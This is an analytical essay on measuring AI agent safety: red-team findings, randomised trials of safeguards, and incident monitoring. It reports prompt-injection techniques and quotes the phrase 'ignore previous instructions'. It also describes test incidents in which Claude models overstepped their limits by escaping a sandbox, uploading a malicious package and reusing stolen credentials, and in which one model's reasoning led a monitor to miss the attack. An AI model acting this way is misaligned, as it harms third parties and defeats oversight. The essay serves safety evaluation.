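Comparing rates is better than comparing raw counts, because testers attacked some versions much more than others. But a single flaw is a weak basis for a rate. If the production version were no stronger than the last generation, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the two later versions, it replaced half the questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question.

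No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty was partly due to who took part.

### Why a count of findings is not a measure of safety

A long list of findings is as hard to interpret as a short one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of retraining an agent on attacks found by an automated red team. Two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

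The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. With the most successful method, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed injections in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

He and colleagues think the larger collection was mostly a few tricks, reworded. One common trick is to announce that the user's task is finished and then give the agent a new one. To check, they had an AI model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Every 25 training steps, they scored how well the strategies found so far could explain a separate set of attacks. For both tools, the score stopped improving early, although the tools went on to produce thousands more successful injections. Both tools had a mechanism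 to encourage variety, but it rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

The evidence that the larger collection weakened the agent is thinner than the evidence for repetition. The test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. Attacks hijacked 19 tasks with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one, a difference slightly short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. In three further comparisons, the larger collection did worse in two, by only one or two tasks, and better by one task in the third. The experiment shows that 7,132 successes can leave an agent no safer than 4,282, though it doesn't prove that more findings make an agent weaker. A vendor who advertises thousands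 of blocked attacks should therefore say how many different techniques they represent. Good–Turing estimation also requires sorting the attacks by technique.

Flaw counts can be misleading in ordinary software too. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, however many its owner repairs. In Ozment's example, a company with a bounty repairs four flaws, while a rival that has no bounty and has not looked for flaws advertises that nobody has found any in its product. Customers switch to the rival.

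### Machine-written reports

AI has made plausible reports easy to write, but somebody still has to check them. The maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, closed their bounty in January 2026 because they were receiving too many machine-written reports. Once a bounty has closed, nobody can use a lack of reports to estimate the price of a flaw. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a similar surge.

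To deter frivolous reports, Schechter's original design, as Ozment describes it, requires every tester to include a program that demonstrates the flaw, and testers may have to pay a fee to cover the cost of checking. OpenAI's new rules serve the same purpose by paying a bonus for high-quality reports and encouraging a reliable demonstration. A demonstration is harder to judge when an agent behaves differently on each run, because staff may have to repeat an injection many times to see whether it works half the time. A fee or an invitation-only scheme would reduce worthless reports, but it could also exclude an unknown amateur like the lawyer from Melbourne.

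## Randomised trials of safeguards

A randomised trial can measure how much harm a safeguard prevents among the people who rely on it. A bug bounty cannot, though it can show that the safeguard is hard to break. Researchers have run large trials of one security control, training employees to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Experiments on people who supervise AI agents followed in 2025 and 2026.

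### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its employees simulated phishing emails in eight months of 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 people. Each person received one email a month, from a set of ten, and failed the test by clicking on its link. The click opened a web page, and its content depended on the group to which the medical centre had randomly assigned the employee:

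- The control group saw an error page that did not mention phishing.
- The generic static group saw general tips on avoiding phishing.
- The generic interactive group answered questions about an example email.
- The contextual static group saw the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on.
- The contextual interactive group answered questions about that email.

Each group had about 3,950 people and contained four subgroups that received the emails in different orders, so that no group had an easier series than another.

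On average across the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. In a trial of this size, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is small. Medical researchers often convert such a difference into the number of people they must treat to prevent one bad outcome. By that measure, the training prevented one click for every 59 phishing emails sent to trained employees.

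The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Earlier laboratory studies had more promising results. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a review, lists experiments with as few as 36 participants in which training improved performance. Laboratory volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and in one study 15 minutes. At the medical centre, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. The training may have worked under ideal conditions (efficacy), but it did little in practice (effectiveness) because most people closed the page.

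Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but did not finish it. They may already have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a static session did no better than those who didn't. The trial can't show how much of the difference the training caused, because the medical centre randomly assigned the sessions but not who completed them.

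UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend technical measures instead of training, such as password managers that work only on the correct website. That may be good advice, but the trial did not compare training with those measures. It also counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and used emails adapted from a vendor's library. It was a static test, and an attacker who sent only the vacation email would have done much better than the average.

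Two other large studies were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that 801 people in the group with voluntary training clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm and also found the training ineffective.

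### What random assignment adds

The same kind of training can look very effective in a study without a control group. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for 12 months in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* and reported that simulated attacks succeeded half as often within six months. But the training programme covered every employee. The emails also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the improvement.

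A comparison between people who happened to receive training and people who didn't can be even more misleading. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records for 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one simulated email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. This gap overstates the effect of the training, because people had to click to be trained, so the trained group consisted of people who tend to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

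A company that compared users who keep permission prompts on with users who switch them off would have trouble telling whether the prompts prevent accidents. Cautious people probably keep the prompts on, so they would have fewer accidents even if the prompts did nothing. Random assignment avoids this problem because, on average, the groups differ only in whether they have the safeguard.

### A trial of permission policies

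The closest equivalent for agents is an experiment from August 2026 that Yan describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan preregistered the outcomes and the rules for excluding participants before collecting the main data. The participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

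The experiment compared three designs. With run-time approval, participants allowed or denied every action. With automatic review, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. With a user-written policy, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The main measure of protection was the share of overreaching actions that each design blocked.

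| | Run-time approval | Automatic review | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than run-time approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

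The policies were weak mainly because people avoided committing themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This sent most of the overreaching actions back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. The run-time approval group approved 40% of its prompts for the same seven actions. Yan treats this part of the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't explain why people who had written rules approved a larger share.

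The final comparison is not fully randomised. Yan first assigned participants to all three designs at random, then recruited more people for the policy group alone because it was small. Among the 94 participants recruited before that change, the policies blocked 25.0 points less overreach than run-time approval. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although only 16 of these 94 had written policies.

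Trials can also measure how much useful work a safeguard blocks. Participants with run-time approval let through 94% of the necessary actions. In the first sample, the policy group let through 3.8 percentage points more, so its weaker protection came with at most a small gain in useful work.

The experiment took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. It also defined overreach strictly. Letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight counted as a failure, though 88% of the people with run-time approval allowed it and many of them may have been glad of the call. The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so unlike Anthropic's comparison of human and classifier review, the experiment did not test how well a model decides alone.

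### Other experiments on supervision

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 people to complete tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. One agent, for example, recommended a malicious software package. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three warnings. The share of people who noticed something wrong was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task.

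Every group received a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the single notice helped. Li and colleagues also give inconsistent group sizes, with 101, 103 and 99 people when describing the assignment but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The low rates are striking, but the differences between the warnings need confirmation.

The choice of comparison also limits *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people performed some online tasks alone and supervised an agent on others. They fell for fewer manipulative web designs while supervising, though supervising took some attention and effort. This comparison measures the effect of giving a person an agent, but measuring the effect of adding a supervisor to an agent would require a control group of unsupervised agents.

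*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people refuse unsafe requests. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless the user knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces.

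| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

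Hossain and colleagues do not state that they assigned the volunteers at random, and they did not preregister the analysis. The evidence that more information helps is fairly good, but the difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance.

The number of harmless requests refused for each unsafe action stopped depends on how common unsafe requests are. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment, a company that replaced the short description with the summary would have to process about 3,200 requests to stop one more unsafe action. Over those requests, its staff would refuse about 190 more harmless ones and spend roughly 15 more hours on decisions. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe action would delete a production database, but not if it would send an email with minor formatting errors.

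People may also behave differently after months of approving requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents and found that they approved a larger share of it as they gained experience. The study had no randomised comparison, so better code could explain part of the rise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. The experiments by Yan, Hossain and colleagues, and Li and colleagues lasted about 11 to 40 minutes, too short to detect either effect.

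A safeguard that involves no human decision allows a better comparison than random assignment can, because developers can continue the same run with and without it. A drug trial can't give a patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind their summary by replaying each agent's run up to the first critical action, then continuing it once with the software blocking suspicious actions and once without. For one agent, blocking reduced the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

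### When attackers move to the control group

A standard trial assumes that treating one person does not change another person's risk. That assumption is reasonable for blood pressure pills, but it may fail for safeguards because attackers can switch to unprotected targets.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month against the customers of an agent service, and 10% succeed. A new safeguard cuts the success rate to 5%, and the developer gives it to a random half of the customers. If the attackers can tell who has the safeguard, they may move 300 of their attempts to customers without it.

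| Situation | Attempts on protected customers | Break-ins among them | Attempts on unprotected customers | Break-ins among them | Total break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Half have it, and attackers do not move | 500 | 25 | 500 | 50 | 75 |
| Half have it, and attackers move | 200 | 10 | 800 | 80 | 90 |
| Everybody has it | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

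If the attackers move, protected customers suffer 10 break-ins and the others 80, so the trial shows a reduction of 87.5%. But the total has fallen by only 10%, and it would fall by 50% if everybody had the safeguard. Even a safeguard that stopped no attacks could pass such a trial. If it scared away as many attackers, protected customers would suffer 20 break-ins and the others 80, an apparent reduction of 75% with no change in the total.

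A trial can also underestimate a safeguard's effect. If the safeguard identifies attackers and the service bans them from every account, unprotected customers benefit too.

Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect unvaccinated neighbours. They can address it with a cluster-randomised trial, assigning whole villages or neighbourhoods and comparing total cases in each. They can also vary the share of residents vaccinated to see how much the unvaccinated benefit. A developer could likewise assign the safeguard to all customers in some countries or industries and to none in others. If each cluster in the example faced 1,000 attempts, the developer would count 50 break-ins with the safeguard and 100 without it, and correctly conclude that the safeguard halves them.

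Randomising clusters instead of individuals requires a larger trial, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so each person adds less information. With m people per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises individuals. For 100 customers per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, that is about six times as many. Cluster randomisation also works only if attackers seldom cross between clusters. Villages in a clinical trial are far apart, but an attacker who hides a prompt injection in a popular software package can reach customers in every country at once.

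Accidents rarely cause this kind of interference. Giving one company an undo function does not make another company's agent more likely to delete a database. In the phishing trial, the medical centre sent all the attacks itself, which avoided the interference but meant the trial could not show how real attackers would respond to the training.

### Rare harms and withheld safeguards

A trial needs about 70 harmful events to detect a halving of their rate, and disasters like the one at PocketOS are too rare for most companies to collect that many. Medical researchers often count a more common event that should predict the serious one, such as high blood pressure instead of strokes. Ho and colleagues similarly counted clicks.

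A trial can mislead when it measures a substitute for the outcome that matters. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. More patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. A permission prompt could fail similarly if it reduced unsafe approvals during a trial but annoyed users so much that they later switched off all prompts.

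Withholding a safeguard may also be unethical. Doctors generally accept a randomised trial only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and the control group usually receives the best existing treatment instead of nothing. A cloud provider that knew about the PocketOS deletion could hardly justify denying half its customers a 48-hour undo period. But it could compare that period with a longer one, or test a new classifier against the one already in use.

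Simulating harm reduces the ethical problem but makes the trial less realistic. A company can also randomise the order of a rollout. If it can install a safeguard for only a tenth of its customers each week, it can choose each week's customers at random and compare them with those still waiting. Customers wait no longer overall than they would in an ordinary rollout. As in medical trials, an independent committee can watch the results and stop the trial if one group is clearly suffering more harm.

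### Trials of a product that keeps changing

A trial as long as the eight-month phishing study might end up describing a combination of agent and safeguard that nobody uses any more.

Two trial designs from medicine help, the adaptive trial and the platform trial. In an adaptive trial, researchers set rules in advance for changing the trial as results arrive, such as dropping a treatment that is doing badly, assigning more patients to one that is doing well, or stopping early. In a platform trial, researchers can add or drop treatments while keeping a common protocol and a shared control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments was a platform trial. It began in March 2020 and by June had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third and that hydroxychloroquine did not help.

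A shared control group also reduces the number of runs needed. In the earlier example of a safeguard that halves a 1% harm rate, each group needed about 4,700 runs. Testing four safeguards in separate trials would take eight groups, or about 37,600 runs, while a platform trial with one control group would take five groups, or about 23,500 runs. UC San Diego Health had the same advantage when it compared four kinds of training with a single control group.

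Both designs need strict statistical rules. If a developer checks the results five times during a trial and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test, the chance of declaring a useless safeguard effective is about 14%. Adaptive trials therefore require stronger evidence at each early check. Control runs from before a model update are also a poor comparison for a safeguard added to the trial afterwards, because the new model may make fewer dangerous attempts. Researchers should compare each safeguard only with control runs from the same period, even though this means discarding some data.

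Here, "adaptive" refers to the choice of treatments, not the attacks, so either design can still miss a new prompt injection. Neither design can speed up a trial of long-term human behaviour. Yan recruited participants for a simulated trial in two days, but measuring whether supervisors grow careless over six months takes six months.

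## Monitoring and incident data from live systems

Post-market surveillance of drugs and threat monitoring of computer systems can both catch harms that pre-release testing missed. But nobody assigns safeguards at random or controls who comes under attack, and some failures leave no trace, so failure rates are hard to estimate from monitoring data.

### How a signal leads to a change

Post-market surveillance worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants. The US licensed it in August 1998, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants, and health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one in 10,000 infants.

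Officials could interpret 15 reports because they knew roughly how many infants had received the vaccine and how common the condition was without it. For many drugs they have no such figures, so they compare reports with one another. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(a / all reports about the drug) ÷ (c / all reports about other drugs)

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a given side effect, and c is the number that link other drugs to it. If 20 of 200 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 10. A ratio this high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the risk, because a news story about the drug and liver damage could raise the ratio with no change in harm. If agent developers pooled their incident reports, analysts could check in the same way whether unwanted deletions make up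 an unusually large share of the reports about one agent.

Threat monitoring depends more on software and less on people's suspicions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how its threat team responded to people who tried to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The team disrupted each operation, used what it learned to strengthen the safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. This work has to continue indefinitely. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

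| | Drug surveillance | Threat monitoring of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A doctor, patient or company suspects that a drug did harm | Software flags an action, a victim complains, or another company discloses a similar incident |
| Who holds the denominator | Nobody exactly, though sales and prescription records give estimates | The developer, for sessions on its own servers |
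| How a signal leads to a change | Analysts check the cases and often commission a study, then the regulator changes the label or the maker withdraws the drug | Staff confirm the incident, block the action or account, and update the safeguard |
| Usual speed | Months to years | Seconds for an automatic block, days for an investigation, months if no alarm goes off |

An agent's developer doesn't have to disclose how many sessions the agent has run, so customers usually see only the incidents that reach the press. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody knows the total number of sessions.

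### Miles as a shared denominator

In road safety, companies, regulators and researchers all measure exposure in miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. The peer-reviewed study, by Waymo employees, takes mileage from Waymo's public figures and crashes from the company's reports to the US road safety regulator.

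Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The 56.7 million miles driven were still far too few to compare deaths, because human drivers would have averaged only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

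Even with miles as a shared unit, the researchers had to match vehicles, roads and places, because a mile on an empty motorway carries less risk than a mile through city intersections. Agent sessions probably vary more than miles, so comparing incident rates per session would require similar matching, at least by the agent's permissions and how much outside text it reads.

### What field data say about ordinary security controls

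Researchers have far more field data on older security controls than on agent safeguards. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared organisations' security controls with the incidents they suffered. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach), for example by closing unused network ports, was consistently the most effective control. Installing security updates quickly came second.

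The studies used several kinds of data, each with a different blind spot:

- Insurance claims record real losses, and an insurer knows how many customers did not claim. But the insurer can sometimes deal with an incident before it becomes a claim.
- Network scans cover many organisations without relying on their word, but they detect only equipment that faces the internet.
- Questionnaires can ask about internal controls, but organisations may describe these inaccurately.
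- Software companies' own records are detailed, but a vendor is unlikely to publish a study that makes its product look useless.

The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Six of its results were:

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.58 |
| Managing accounts with special privileges | 2.92 |
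| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, ranked last of the 11 controls Marsh tested. Yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations introduce it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. The same is probably true of agent safeguards. In the PocketOS incident, Railway had an undo function, but it did not cover the interface the agent used.

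Marsh's figures also don't prove that the controls caused the difference. Training ranks above multi-factor authentication in the table, although the randomised trial at UC San Diego Health found that phishing training did little. Companies that train their staff may be more careful in other ways. Another study found that 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81% of those that didn't. Ransomware locks data until someone pays, and a second login step does nothing to restore locked files, so using one was probably a sign of a better-run security department.

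Confounding can also make a useful control look harmful. In *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or installing updates, with more break-ins. They explain this with a causal model in which harm depends on security, threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much they can attack). Banks, for example, have strong controls but still suffer many attacks because criminals want what banks have.

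Suppose 2,000 companies use coding agents, and half of them enforce a strict permission policy. The policy halves any company's risk of a break-in, but the companies that attackers target most are the most likely to adopt it.

| | Companies with the policy | Break-ins | Companies without it | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often attacked | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Seldom attacked | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
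| All | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 112 (11.2%) |

An analyst who had only the bottom row would conclude that the policy raises the risk by almost half. Woods and Böhme found that security does help to explain who gets compromised once researchers account for threat and exposure, especially if they measure security in several ways. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, exposure, measured by the number of addresses and domains a company managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

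None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Woods and Seymour still trust the top two results, because both recur across different kinds of data and make technical sense. They give less weight to the lack of evidence for other controls, since researchers tend to study what a network scan can detect. A scan would not detect an agent's permission settings either.

### Prompt injection in the wild

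Measurements of prompt injection outside the laboratory began to appear in 2026, and they mostly count attempts rather than successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". It then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

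Website owners had placed about 80% of these injections on their own sites, often to confuse or turn away the AI programs that collect their content. Khodayari and colleagues then added cases from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, typically by making it produce nonsense, and 1,521 were meant to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Another 157 contained commands that could do damage, such as deleting files or database tables.

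The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. These rates are much lower than those in the adaptive tests because most people who put injections on websites copy a standard phrase and don't test it against a particular safeguard. In this data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

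The count is a lower bound because the search could find only injections that resembled known ones. It would miss an ordinary-looking instruction that an attacker wrote for one company's agent. Google's security team searched the same archive with a similar method and also found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. But its repeated scans showed malicious injections rising by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive omits most social media, so the team could not say whether injections were rising there too.

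The prevalence of injection attempts also depends on what an agent reads. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub came from project owners instructing their own agents. A filter that blocked all such text would mainly stop legitimate instructions. The study also cites earlier work that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, more than 1,000 times the share found in web pages, though the detection methods differed. A company whose agent sorts job applications would therefore badly underestimate injection attempts if it relied on the web figure.

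Security vendors publish higher numbers. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, reports that the security company Check Point recorded a fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Those prompts came only from systems Check Point monitored, and some detections may be false alarms or harmless tests. None of these sources counted the agents that did harm after reading an injection.

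### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Both the developer and the victims may fail to notice a failure. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its own tests for similar incidents. It began on 23 July, found three by the next day and notified those affected on 27 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents either.

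In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration there was. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database. In all of the incidents, the models were overreaching in pursuit of a task, with no attacker involved.

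In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million most suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Even with complete logs, the failure rate depends on which runs the developer counts. The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Claude broke into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The wider search gives seven in 481 million, including the run from the fourth incident, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, largely because that search included a huge number of transcripts from work unrelated to hacking.

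The incidents undermine evidence from sandboxes in more than one way. Anthropic and its testing partner had assumed the sandbox was sealed, and a clean record in a sandbox that nobody has tried to get out of says little about its walls. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in tests of this kind, so the incidents do not measure how often a released product fails. (In a separate incident that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions, British government testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.)

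Simulations may also fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world. Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model had reasoned, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. The newer models might behave better on the real internet if they recognised it as real, or just as badly if they mistook it for another test. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

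Investigators can also draw the wrong conclusions from a single incident. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. In September, Anthropic reported that when it reran the model from the moment it had stopped, the model backed off only about 5% of the time. Anthropic had also initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task.

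People who monitor agents can replay an incident, which gives them an advantage over drug-safety analysts, who can't rerun a patient's treatment. Anthropic also changed details of the transcripts to see what would have stopped each model. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Developers can use such replays to learn why a failure happened, but not to estimate how often it will happen again.

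### Attacks rose within a season

A field measurement also goes out of date when attackers become more active. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* said much the same about the exploitation of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

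These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because attackers can use AI against old flaws as well as new ones. But part of the gap probably exists because victims need time to notice and report attacks. A company that checked official assessments in October would have missed a change already under way.

The attackers were using agent software originally built for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions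 and it broke into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

Most of these were attacks by agents on ordinary systems, and they don't show that criminals were hijacking other people's agents more often. They are still relevant to companies that use agents. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, and the agent at PocketOS found such a key.

Suppose an agent service faces 100 attacks per million sessions in spring and 2% succeed, causing two break-ins. By autumn, attacks have risen to 500 per million sessions, but a better safeguard has cut the success rate to 1%. The service now has five break-ins per million sessions, so its safeguard looks worse although it has improved. A developer who records attempts and successes separately can see both changes, provided that its monitors detect the failed attempts.

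Incident counts may also stop rising because investigators cannot take on more cases. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) reported in December that some security firms could not keep up with demand, though not all firms agreed. A firm that can investigate only 50 incidents a month will record at most 50, however many occur.

### Unseen failures and late alarms

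A developer can estimate how many incidents its monitor misses by staging some. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 staged incidents and has also caught six real ones, there have probably been around ten real incidents. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the staged incidents resemble the real ones.

Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards would have caught two and missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Catching two of three incidents is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

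Even a monitor that misses nothing can prevent harm only if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is permanent

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person who received an alert would have had no chance to stop it. PyPI's defences were quick by most standards but still too slow for 15 systems. Drug surveillance has the same limitation, because the patients in the first reports have already been harmed, but it can protect the much larger number who have not yet taken the drug. Monitoring an agent service can likewise protect later customers, but it does little for a company that loses its only copy of its records in the first incident.

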